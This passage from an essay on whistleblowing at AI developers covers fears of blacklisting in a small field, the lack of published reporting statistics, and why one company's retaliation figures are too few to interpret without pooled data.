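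The small number of employers probably matters too. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious dangers. In a field that small, a hiring manager can easily find out why someone left her last job. If the Movchan survey is sound, fear of a blacklist is well documented, but there is little evidence on whether one exists. Several prominent critics of OpenAI have moved to Anthropic or to research groups, which suggests that people with strong reputations, at least, can fall out with one company and still find work in the field.

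Companies could show much of what happens to people who report, and whether reporting works, by publishing their own figures. None of the six developers that AIWI assessed does so, whereas 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The most informative figure would be the share of people who leave within a year of reporting, compared with the share among similar colleagues who did not report.

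A single company would have too few reports to show much about whether it punishes people who file them. Suppose that 20 people a year file a safety concern and that 10% of comparable staff leave in a normal year. On average, two of the 20 would leave anyway. Even if the company never punished anyone, four or more would leave in about 13% of years, so four departures could easily be chance. An independent body would have to pool records from all the large developers over several years. It would also need to know who filed the reports, so staff would have to trust it more than they now seem to trust their employers.
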